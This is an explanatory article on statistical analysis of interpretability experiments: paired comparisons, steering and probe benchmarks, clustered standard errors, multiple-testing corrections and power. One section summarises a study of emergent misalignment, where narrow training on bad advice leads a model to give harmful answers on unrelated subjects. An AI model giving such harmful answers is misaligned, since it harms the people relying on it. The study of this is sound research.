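All the methods in this table except full finetuning were tested on the same 500 concepts at a given layer, so comparisons between them are paired. Wu and colleagues ran full finetuning on only the first 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model, because of limited resources. Its average is 0.676, compared with 0.615 for LoRA overall and 0.639 for LoRA on the smaller model alone. A fair comparison would use LoRA's scores on the same 20 concepts.

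Comparisons between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B aren't paired either, because each model has its own list of concepts. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model. The larger model probably follows such prompts better, but an easier list could account for part of the gap.

The prompting scores also show roughly how much an average can vary for reasons unrelated to the method. Prompting doesn't act on any particular layer, yet it scored 0.698 in the test for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.731 in the test for layer 20. The 0.033 difference must come from the concepts, the instructions, the wording of the prompts or the sampled answers.

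#### How certain the rankings are

Wu and colleagues ran paired t tests on the detection scores and found no significant gaps among difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1. The three methods had nearly equal average scores but followed different patterns across layers. ReFT-r1 had the highest score of any method at three of the four layers. At the fourth, layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.869, below a classifier that only counts words (0.912).

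For steering, AxBench reports average scores without confidence intervals and calls some differences significant without naming a test. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, difference in means averaged 0.297 and the SAE 0.177, a lead of 0.120. Because scores must lie between 0 and 2, the paired differences can have a standard deviation of at most 0.97 with these averages. With 500 concepts, the widest possible 95% confidence interval for the lead is 0.035 to 0.205, so the lead is unlikely to be due to which concepts were sampled.

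At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, difference in means leads by only 0.018, and the widest possible confidence interval runs from −0.050 to 0.086. Its win rate is 52.2%, with an interval of 47.8% to 56.6% if no concepts tied. Ties would narrow that interval, and there may be many, because both methods probably scored zero on a lot of concepts. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether difference in means is better at this layer, but the 500 paired differences probably would be.

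Win rates against SAEs don't show how two other methods compare with each other. Prompting beat SAEs more often than ReFT-r1 did, but ReFT-r1 may still have beaten prompting on many concepts.

### A rebuttal with different concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench largely because their features had poor labels. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Wu and colleagues had raised the same concern that these labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

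Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features in a different way:

1. Take posts from eleven forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".
2. For every feature and tag, measure how well the feature's activity on a post predicts the tag.
3. Drop tags that occur fewer than 50 times, and features that a separate score suggests will steer poorly.
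4. Keep the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each feature on 20 instructions. They chose the strength separately for each pair by cross-validation, repeatedly picking the best strength on 15 instructions and scoring it on the other five. They describe this as a change from AxBench, which they believe used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose a separate strength for each concept, so this tuning is unlikely to explain the better results.

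#### The paired comparison

Jørgensen and Hansen also prompted the model to include each tag, using the same 20 instructions, so this comparison is paired. Prompting still scored higher overall. The gap mostly closed when they scored only whether the answer contained the concept, so steering's disadvantage is mainly in fluency or in following the instruction.

The plots show bootstrap intervals around the averages and a point for every tag, which is more information than AxBench's table of averages gives. An interval for the paired difference would show more directly how far steering falls behind prompting on these tags.

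#### The unpaired comparison

To support the stronger claim that SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, Jørgensen and Hansen compare their own SAE scores with the LoRA scores published for AxBench, which are 0.602 and 0.580 on the larger model. The LoRA scores come from different concepts, layers and instructions than the SAE scores.

The Stack Exchange tags seem to be easier than the AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding simpler labels better, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. If every method scored 0.2 higher on the tags, an SAE that scored 0.6 on them would match LoRA's published score but trail the 0.8 that LoRA would get on the tags. Running LoRA on the same tags would make the comparison paired.

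As a control, they steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, and the results largely agreed with AxBench. The higher scores therefore seem to come from the choice of features and labels, not from another difference in the test.

Part of the improvement comes from the features themselves, since Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random ones when they restored the Neuronpedia labels. AxBench estimates how well a randomly sampled feature steers towards its automatic label. In their rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen estimate how well the best-matched features steer towards popular topics, using at most 550 pairs per layer from an SAE with about 131,000 features. Both results can be right, because an SAE could contain several hundred features that steer well among many thousands that do not.

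#### The case for their selection

Selecting features this way makes sense because a mislabeled feature will fail the test however well it steers. For example, a feature might respond to baseball but have the label "statistics". Someone who wants to steer a model towards baseball can also look for a feature that matches, so the average over well-matched features is the relevant one for them. It is less relevant to someone who needs to steer towards an arbitrary concept.

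Jørgensen and Hansen chose the pairs mainly by how well features matched tags in existing text, which is a less serious problem than choosing them by their steering results. They did use steering results to tune the selection procedure, but only from layer 32 and seven of the forums, holding out layer 17 and the other four forums. They also filtered for features likely to steer well, which is closer to selecting on the outcome, although removing this filter reduced performance only modestly.

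### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The datasets play the part of concepts here. For most tests they counted the gain on each dataset as follows:

1. Train five ordinary kinds of classifier on the model's activations.
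2. Choose the one that does best on validation data, and record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the candidates and repeat the choice.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The experiment is a paired comparison of a researcher who can use SAE probes and one who cannot. The probe for each dataset is chosen without using the test data, so adding SAE probes as candidates can lower the test score as well as raise it. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on only 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

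On the other 99 datasets, the effect is exactly zero because both researchers chose the same classifier. The average over all 113 is therefore about an eighth of the average over the 14 datasets where the choice changed. If SAE probes lowered performance by 0.01 on average where the procedure chose them, the overall average would be about −0.001. A zero means only that another method scored better on the validation data, not that SAE probes did equally well. As in McNemar's test, only the cases that changed provide information about the direction of the effect.

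Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples, with very unbalanced classes, and with wrong labels added to the training data. In the last test, the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probes showed no meaningful average gain in any of these tests, although under some conditions the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets.

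The plots show 95% intervals across datasets. These may be too narrow because some datasets form clusters. At least two use news headlines, and three concern historical figures. Wider intervals would not turn the result into a gain, but they would make a small gain harder to rule out.

#### Counting wins

Kantamneni and colleagues also counted how often SAE probes beat the baselines. SAE probes that read only the last token of the text (a token is a word or part of a word) won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6% of a random selection of 60 datasets. That win rate fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too, so the 19.6% figure had overstated the SAE probes' advantage.

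These percentages probably describe fewer datasets than the 60 selected. No whole number out of 60 gives 2.2%, 19.6% or 8.7%, but 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 do. If 46 is right, the SAE probes had a net five fewer wins against the stronger baseline. Win rates also count a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1, and some test sets had only 100 examples, too few to measure small leads reliably.

#### A reversal inside one dataset

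One of the 113 datasets, CoLA, contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of these sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25% of them. When they used the majority judgments as the correct labels, a classifier built on a single SAE feature was about as accurate as logistic regression.

However, the single feature did considerably better on the sentences with disputed labels. If two classifiers are equally accurate overall and one is better on a quarter of the sentences, it must be worse on the rest. The feature could be more useful for finding labelling errors than its overall accuracy suggests, although logistic regression also led the researchers to suspect the labels.

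### Steering that works on average and fails on many prompts

An intervention with a positive average effect can also do the opposite of what researchers intended in many cases. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets, each about one behaviour, such as willingness to accept new goals. Each question has two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. They compared the same prompt with and without steering to measure how far the steering vector shifted Llama2-7B's preference towards the matching answer.

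The seven types of prompt used to build the vectors differed in whether they included instructions, examples or a ready-made answer. Averaged over the 36 datasets, vectors from every type shifted the model in the intended direction. But they shifted it the wrong way on 29% to 43% of individual prompts, depending on the type. In single datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that responded least, vectors from some types of prompt shifted the model the wrong way on average.

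Trial noise can't explain these reversals, because Braun and colleagues read the model's preference directly from its internal scores for the two answers, so repeating a test would give the same result. Variation in the steering vectors is also unlikely to explain them. The main tests used 250 training examples, and vectors built from different samples of 200 to 500 examples pointed in almost the same direction. Some reversals may be very small, though, because the count includes any shift below zero.

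A confidence interval for the average effect does not show what share of the individual effects fall below zero. If the effects are roughly normal, that share depends only on their average divided by their standard deviation. The number of standard errors between the average and zero also depends on the number of items, n, because it equals that ratio multiplied by √n.

| Share of effects below zero | Average ÷ standard deviation | Standard errors above zero, 8 items | 50 items | 500 items |
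|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 28.7 |
| 29% | 0.55 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| 43% | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

An average must be about two standard errors above zero to be significant, or 2.4 with eight items. With 500 items, the average is clearly positive even if 43% of the effects are negative. A larger sample makes the average more precise without making the intervention more reliable.

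#### The earlier finding

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already found this pattern on 40 datasets. They steered each prompt at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on those prompts.

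In some datasets the effects also fell into two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero. The average then lies between the clusters and may be close to the effect for hardly any of the prompts.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to question format. They had balanced how often the matching answer appeared as option A or B, but steering still worked better for one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each question with the answers in both orders and averaging the two effects before counting how many averages are negative.

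The paper criticises earlier work for making over-optimistic claims based on averages without error bars. Its plots show the whole distribution of effects, which is more informative than error bars would be.

### Which concepts respond

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to try to predict which concepts respond to steering. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. The accuracy of its predictions shows whether the output step can already decode the concept at that layer.

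He tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer, and measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer. The increase varied greatly between families. On Llama-8B, it was 0.77 when steering towards a continent, but typically less than 0.01 when steering towards "odd" or "even".

Across the 24 families, the rank correlation between logit-lens accuracy and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. With so few families, a correlation of 0.86 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.94. Billa acknowledges that families with almost no accuracy inflate the correlation, since they also show almost no steering effect. When he left out families with an accuracy of 0.1 or less, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three.

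The prediction also depended on matching the families carefully. Across an earlier set with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant, so the prediction may do poorly on an ordinary list of mixed concepts.

His results for the Pythia models show that an average effect can come from a minority of the concepts. From the smallest model to the largest, the average rise in probability grew from 0.011 to 0.037, and the number of steerable families from 5 to 9 out of 23. If the other families contributed nothing, the steerable ones averaged about 0.05 in the smallest model and 0.09 in the largest. A sample of eight families could easily contain one steerable family or five, and its average would vary with that number.

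Logit-lens accuracy on one model also predicted steering effects on others, with a correlation of 0.85 between Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B. This suggests that the concepts that respond to steering are similar across models. If so, pairing by concept would make a comparison of two models' steering effects more precise.

#### Unresponsive concepts and poor tuning

A concept can also seem unresponsive because researchers steered at the wrong layer or strength. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer differs between concepts. They recommend searching for a good layer and strength for each concept, and tried 50 combinations per search. Many earlier studies used the same layer or strength for every concept.

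Some differences remained after tuning. Concepts whose directions changed more with context tended to score lower, even at the best settings the search found. The correlation between this change and the best score was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the best scores.

If researchers tune one method for each concept but use fixed settings for the other, each paired difference includes the benefit of tuning. Pairing doesn't remove that benefit, because tuning affects only one of the two scores. Both methods need a similar amount of tuning, and the final scores need to come from separate data.

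### What to show beside an average

Studies should publish the effect for every concept and state how many effects are negative. A plot with one point per concept would show whether there is a second cluster, whether a few concepts dominate the average, and whether a large group shows no effect. A downloadable table would let other researchers add a new method to the comparison using the same concepts.

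Win rates should be reported with a separate count of ties. If a tie counts as half a win, a method with a win rate of 58.7% could have won on 58.7% of concepts and lost on the other 41.3%, or it could have won on 17.4%, tied on the rest, and lost on none.

Trial noise can make the share of negative effects misleading. Suppose a method raises every concept's true score by 0.1, but noise gives each measured effect a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31% of the measured effects will be negative, even though no concept got worse. Studies with only a few answers per concept should report the uncertainty of each effect, or run more trials before counting negative effects.

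In the invented table of eight concepts, the rate fell by 2 points for orchids and 1 point for granite. Even with 1,000 trials per rate, each change has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither concept clearly got worse. If the eight concepts were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share with a negative measured effect would be 3% to 65%. Eight concepts are too few to estimate that share precisely, but a paper can easily report all eight effects.

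## Published analyses with many probes on the same concepts

Researchers can probe the same set of concepts many times with little extra work, by training a probe at every layer, before and after every attention head, or in several models. A study of 500 concepts and 50 heads produces 25,000 results but still covers only 500 concepts. An analyst who treats each result as an independent observation can get a confidence interval several times too narrow for any claim about other concepts.

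### Fifty attention heads

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers tested whether any single head helps Gemma3-27B notice an injected concept:

1. Estimate how strongly each head pushes the model towards "Yes" over "No", and keep the 50 heads with the largest estimates.
2. Label each of the 500 concepts as detected or undetected, dividing them at a detection rate of 32%.
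3. Train one linear probe to predict the label from the activations just before the model adds a head's output, and another from the activations just after.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the "before" probe from that of the "after" probe.

The comparison is paired, because both probes classify the same concepts. The average change in accuracy was −0.1% ± 0.3%.

Neither the main text nor the appendix defines the ±. The appendix gives the figure "across all 50 tested heads", so the 0.3 probably describes how much the heads differ, but it could be a standard deviation or a standard error. (A chart in the appendix does define its error bars, as standard errors across five rounds of cross-validation. Those bars belong to individual heads, and the caption describes a different task, telling steered activations from unsteered ones.)

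If 0.3 is a standard error, the 95% interval over heads runs from about −0.7 to 0.5 points. If it is a standard deviation, the standard error is 0.3/√50 = 0.04, and the interval runs from −0.19 to −0.01. In the second case, an analyst could report that the heads make prediction significantly worse, based on an average change of half a concept out of 500.

Neither interval measures how the result would change with other concepts, because all the probes use the same concepts. The probes also share the same labels, some of which may be wrong. Over 100 trials, the measured detection rate for a concept with a true rate of 32% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so some concepts near the threshold end up in the wrong group by chance. Every probe is then trained on the same wrong labels, so comparing heads can't reveal the errors.

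Suppose ten concepts switch between right and wrong at each head, five in each direction. For one head, the standard error from sampling concepts is √10/500, or 0.6 points. If the same ten concepts switched in the same way at every head, averaging over 50 heads would leave the standard error at 0.6 points. Every head would give the same result, so a ± based on the differences between heads would be zero.

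The average is also an indirect test of single heads, since one head that raised accuracy by 5 points would raise the average by only 0.1 points. A separate experiment in the same study provides better evidence. Disabling whole attention layers barely changed detection.

### Redrawing whole concepts

How much the extra probes add depends on how similar their results are. Suppose a study reads n concepts with H probes. If each difference has variance σ², and the differences from any two probes on the same concept have correlation ρ, then

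Var(mean difference) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (H − 1)ρ] / H

Averaging fifty probes cuts the variance to a fiftieth if the correlation ρ between them is 0, and doesn't reduce it at all if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls to 0.51 of its single-probe value, about the same reduction as from two independent probes. Counting every cell as independent would then make the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about five.

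As an extreme example, if 50 probes all produced the same effects as the invented table of eight concepts, the analyst would have 400 rows. Treating those rows as independent would give an interval of 2.7 to 3.3 around the average of 3.0, but the correct t interval would still be 0.10 to 5.90.

The cluster bootstrap avoids this error by redrawing concepts instead of cells:

1. Arrange the differences in a table with one row per concept and one column per probe.
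2. Redraw the concepts with replacement.
3. Each time a concept comes up, take its whole row, with the results from every probe.
4. Average all the cells drawn.
5. Repeat, and take the middle 95% of the averages as in the ordinary bootstrap.

If every probe is tested on every concept, a shortcut is to average the results for each concept and compute a t interval from those averages, with the number of concepts as the sample size. This also avoids the percentile bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too short when there are few concepts.

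Both methods treat the trained probes as fixed. To include variation from training, analysts can retrain the probes on each redrawn set, but they must keep all copies of a concept on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the test set will include concepts from the training data.

### Clustered standard errors

A formula can do the same job without resampling. Miller gives one for paired differences in clusters, which simplifies to

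SE = (1/N) × √[ Σ_c (Σ_i (D_ic − mean D))² ]

N is the total number of rows, and D_ic is difference i in cluster c. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster and then squares each sum, so the standard error grows when deviations in a cluster share a sign, while unrelated deviations partly cancel.

For the 400 copied rows, the clustered formula gives a standard error of 1.15 points, while the formula for independent rows gives 0.16. The correct value is 1.22. The clustered formula, like the bootstrap, doesn't adjust for having only eight concepts, so averaging each concept's rows and using a t interval is safer.

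Miller applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage. MGSM translates each of 250 mathematics questions into ten languages, so each question is much like a concept read by ten probes. MGSM's ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors is 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to the same question. Its 2,500 answers therefore carry about as much information as 700 independent ones.

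These ratios are for one model's average score. The ratio may be smaller for the difference between two models, because subtraction removes some of the effects that questions in a cluster share, such as the effect of a difficult passage. Researchers therefore need to calculate the clustered standard error from their own differences rather than multiply a naive one by three.

### Many answers to the same prompts

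The same problem arises when a model answers each prompt many times. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf compared the model's activations when instructions described the speaker as reckless with its activations when they described the speaker as cautious, and extracted a few directions that separate the two. Removing those directions throughout training lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

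The 27.7% comes from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, over three training runs. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of analysis, which gives an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

The choice of unit can also change the estimate itself. In each training run, eight of the prompts had 50 answers each and the other 75 had four. Pooling the answers would give those eight prompts 57% of the weight, whereas averaging within each prompt gives them less than 10%. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model instead, misalignment rose with the strength of the injection, and the slope was 1.16 times as steep with pooled answers as with prompt averages.

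The unit of analysis hardly affects the conclusion for large effects, but it matters more for a weaker intervention, in which Nadaf prevented training from changing certain combinations of weights. When each test item counted separately, the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541 on a log-probability scale (p = 0.033). With prompts as the unit, it fell by 0.647 (p = 0.052).

Both p-values are one-sided. A two-sided test would roughly double them, and neither result would be significant at the 5% level. Restricting a random set of weight combinations also lowered the preference by 0.149, so part of the drop did not depend on the persona directions.

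A claim of no effect also depends on the unit of analysis. For another test, Nadaf set in advance a range of differences small enough to count as equivalent. The confidence interval fell within that range when the unit was the item, but not when it was the prompt. Nadaf therefore treats the result as a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than evidence of no difference. The same caution applies to the claim that no attention head matters.

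Pairing still helps with fewer units. Nadaf also compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 prompts, the insecure version pushed the model more strongly towards misaligned answers, and the difference was about 7% of the push that both versions shared. Scores under the two versions correlated at 0.99, so the paired interval excluded zero. If their spreads were similar, the unpaired standard error would be about ten times as large, too large to detect the difference.

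### Testing every pair

Testing many probes on the same concepts also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of 50 heads has an effect and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 will look significant.

Mandujano Reyes simulated this problem with four equally good models, which form six pairs, on 400 shared questions. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of 2,000 simulated studies. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but the pairs share models. If model A does well by chance, it may beat both B and C, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer studies.

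The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six pairs, each p-value must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. This lowered the false-alarm rate in the simulation to 4.2%.

The Holm correction gives the same protection but is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next one with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and continue in this way.
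4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

Mandujano Reyes applied both corrections to six open models that answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. The models' scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The table shows the five most significant of the 15 pairs. The unpaired p-values follow from the published accuracies and standard errors.

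| Higher-scoring model | Lower-scoring model | Gap (points) | Unpaired p | Paired p | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | 0.0009 | <0.001 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.0036 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.0038 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.0042 |
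| Yi-6B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.0045 |

Pairing changes the number of significant results only after correction. All five pairs are significant at the uncorrected 5% level with or without pairing. After either correction, three remain significant with pairing and only one without it.

Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests depend on one another, so they remain valid when many probes share the same concepts. They can be needlessly strict if the probes are nearly identical, because 50 such probes amount to little more than one test. The sign-flip test offers a less strict alternative:

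1. Give each concept a random sign, and apply it to that concept's differences from all the probes.
2. Divide each probe's average difference by its standard error, and record the largest result, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat many times, and find the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed.
4. Call a probe's actual result significant if it exceeds that value.

If the probes usually agree, the largest result is rarely much more extreme than the others, so the limit stays close to the limit for a single test.

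None of these corrections can repair p-values that are too small because the analyst counted trials as concepts.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a regression that can estimate all the comparisons together. It has fixed effects for the things being compared and random effects for things that the researcher treats as draws from a larger population. Mandujano Reyes used

score = overall average + model + subject + question + leftover variation

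where the model is the fixed effect, and the subject and question are random effects.

His first version left out the question term. The standard error of the difference between two models was then 0.0157, close to the unpaired value. Adding the term reduced it to 0.0130, close to the paired value of 0.0128 for the largest gap in the table.

For two models on n questions, the standard error is √(2 × leftover variance / n). With 1,497 questions, adding the question term lowered the leftover variance from 0.1834 to 0.1265, which reduced the standard error from 0.0157 to 0.0130.

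The subject term alone couldn't pair the models' answers by question. Every model answers the same questions in every subject, so a hard subject lowers all their scores, and its effect cancels in the comparison even without a subject term. Without a question term, the regression can't identify which six answers belong to the same question, so it treats differences in difficulty within a subject as noise. A study of concepts would lose its pairing in the same way if its mixed model had a term for the category, such as animals or emotions, but none for the concept.

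This mixed model also uses one residual variance for all the language models, so every pair gets the same standard error. The separate paired tests gave standard errors from 0.0113, for Yi-6B and its chat version, to 0.0140, for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Using the shared value changed the p-value for Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B to 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this pair as a borderline case whose result depends on the procedure. The difference would still be significant under the Holm correction, whose limit for the third-smallest p-value is 0.0038.

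If a study repeats trials on each concept, the regression needs another term that lets the effect of the condition differ between concepts. Otherwise, the regression assumes that every concept has the same true effect, and extra trials seem to remove all the uncertainty. Without this term, the standard error for the eight invented concepts would be 0.62 points, which applies only to those eight words. The standard error for concepts in general is 1.22 points.

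### Twelve comparisons on shared sentences

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the study of environmental, social and governance content, is a good example of how to report many related comparisons. The researchers compared each probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer about the same sentence. Four models and three subjects gave 12 comparisons, each on 500 test sentences from company reports and news articles.

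For each comparison, the analysis used a bootstrap that resampled sentences and kept both methods' scores for each sentence together. It also used exact McNemar tests and applied the Holm correction across all 12 comparisons. The probe was more accurate in all 12, by an average of 6.1 points, and the difference remained significant in nine. The bootstrap and McNemar tests identified the same nine.

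The Holm correction changed one conclusion. For Qwen-3-14B on environmental content, the probe led by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.8. The interval excludes zero, but the Holm-adjusted p-value was 0.089.

Winning all 12 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems because the comparisons share test sentences. If they were independent and the methods equally good, one of the methods would win all 12 about once in 2,000 times. But all four models were tested on the same sentences for a given subject, and half of the sentences in the full dataset are common to all three subjects, so one unusual batch of sentences could tilt several comparisons at once.

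For a claim about other concepts, the sample is only three subjects. The probe's average lead was 3.6 points for environmental content, 8.4 for social and 6.3 for governance. A t interval from these averages runs from 0.1 to 12.1 points, but it would be valid only if the three subjects were a random sample of concepts.

The researchers state that their intervals cover the resampling of sentences but not variation between random seeds. They also built artificial paragraphs with different numbers of relevant sentences to run a test. They note that the intervals for this test were somewhat too narrow because the 330 paragraphs for each subject reused sentences from a pool of 1,000. A relevant governance sentence would have appeared in about six paragraphs on average.

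The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the wording of the prompts. The researchers chose the probes' prompts by how well the probes did, but chose the prompts for the model's own answers by how well a third method did. In tests on governance content, changing the prompt moved the accuracy of one type of probe by 3 to 5 points, so better prompts for the model's own answers might have closed part of the 6.1-point gap.

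### Other models and layers

Redrawing concepts or sentences keeps the models fixed. To make a claim about other models as well, researchers can use a two-way bootstrap:

1. Redraw the concepts with replacement.
2. Separately redraw the models with replacement.
3. Take the difference in the cell where each drawn concept meets each drawn model, counting repeats.
4. Average the cells, then repeat and take the middle 95% as before.

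Suppose a study measures an intervention on 100 concepts in four models. The effects have a standard deviation of 6 points between concepts and 4 points between models, with a residual standard deviation of 5 points for individual concept-model pairs. The standard error of the average effect depends on which concepts and models the claim covers.

| Analysis | What it treats as a sample | Standard error (points) |
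|---|---|---|
| Count all 400 cells | every cell separately | 0.4 |
| Redraw concepts | concepts, with the models fixed | 0.65 |
| Redraw concepts and models | both | 2.1 |

These figures come from the variance formula, not from running the bootstrap. Most of the variance in the last row (4²/4 = 4) comes from differences between models. Testing thousands more concepts would reduce the standard error only from 2.1 to about 2.0, while testing 16 models would roughly halve it.

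The two-way bootstrap is unreliable with so few models, for the same reason that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable with few concepts. When most of the variation is between the four models, a percentile interval contains the true average only about 81% of the time. A t interval would need a multiplier of around 3, which would make it extend more than 6 points on each side of the estimate.

Models can also form clusters. Three of the six models in the MMLU-Pro comparison are versions of Mistral and two are versions of Yi, so the six represent only three families. Two of the four models in the study of company reports belong to the Qwen-3 family. Similar results from related models are weaker evidence about a model from another family than similar results from unrelated models would be.

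Resampling layers or heads makes less sense. Nearby layers share much of the same information, and if a study includes every layer of a network, those layers are not a sample. The study can report their average as a fact about that network, with uncertainty only from the concepts and trials. The 50 heads in the Gemma study were selected for having the largest estimated influence, so they are not a random sample of the model's heads.

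Nadaf compared the persona directions with only one random set of directions in each experiment, so the confidence intervals for these controls account for variation across prompts but not across random sets. All the experiments also used a single language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so neither a bootstrap nor a mixed-effects model can estimate how much the results would change in another language model.

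## The risks of small changes measured on few concepts

A study of few concepts can be uninformative even with the right unit of analysis and the right interval. Some tests cannot reach significance with so few concepts, and significant results tend to overstate the change. The way researchers choose the concepts adds problems that no interval can show.

### The smallest p-value a study can reach

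In the sign-flip test, n concepts allow 2ⁿ patterns of plus and minus signs. The result is most extreme when all the effects point the same way, but two patterns still produce it, the observed one and its mirror image. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ, or 2^(1−n).

With five concepts, the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so no change, however large, can be significant at the 5% level. With six, the smallest is 0.031, which requires all six effects to have the same sign. If one has the opposite sign, the p-value is at least 4/64, or 0.0625. A Bonferroni correction for 50 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.001, which requires at least 11 concepts to reach.

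Concepts with unchanged scores don't help, so a study of 100 concepts in which only five scores changed has the same limit as a study of five concepts.

In Pfister and Janczyk's example, where all five people's ratings rose, the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.0625, the smallest it can give with five people. The t test has no such limit and gives 0.003. It gets this smaller p-value by assuming that the effects are normally distributed.

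The scores can also be coarse. With ten trials on each of eight concepts, each detection changes the average detection rate by 1.25 percentage points, so a rise of 2.5 points is only two more detections in 80 trials.

### When one concept changes the verdict

The t interval for the eight invented concepts is 0.10 to 5.90, which excludes zero. The table shows the results of leaving out one concept at a time.

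| Concept left out | Its effect | Average of the other seven | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | +4 | 2.9 | −0.6 to 6.3 |
| justice | +5 | 2.7 | −0.7 to 6.1 |
| orchids | −2 | 3.7 | 0.9 to 6.5 |
| thunder | +3 | 3.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| silk | +1 | 3.3 | −0.1 to 6.7 |
| karma | +8 | 2.3 | −0.5 to 5.1 |
| granite | −1 | 3.6 | 0.5 to 6.6 |
| trees | +6 | 2.6 | −0.7 to 5.8 |

Removing karma, the concept with the largest effect, makes the interval include zero. Removing thunder, whose effect equals the average, does the same, because seven concepts give a larger standard error and a larger multiplier than eight. The interval still excludes zero only when the concept removed is orchids or granite, the two that got worse. The result is fragile mainly because the original interval excluded zero by only a tenth of a point, and karma's large effect contributes little.

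The average itself is steadier, staying between 2.3 and 3.7 when concepts are left out. This is the more useful result, because if the average had collapsed without karma, the study's finding would have depended on that one concept.

### How many concepts a small change needs

The power of a study is the probability that it finds a significant result when there is a true change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the per-concept effects have a standard deviation s and the true average change is d, the number of concepts needed is approximately

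n = (2.8 × s / d)²

The 2.8 is the usual 1.96 plus 0.84, and the added 0.84 puts the true change far enough above the threshold that 80% of estimates pass it. If s is 10 points and d is 3 points, the formula gives 87 concepts, and the t multiplier raises this to about 90. Halving the change researchers want to detect quadruples the number of concepts they need.

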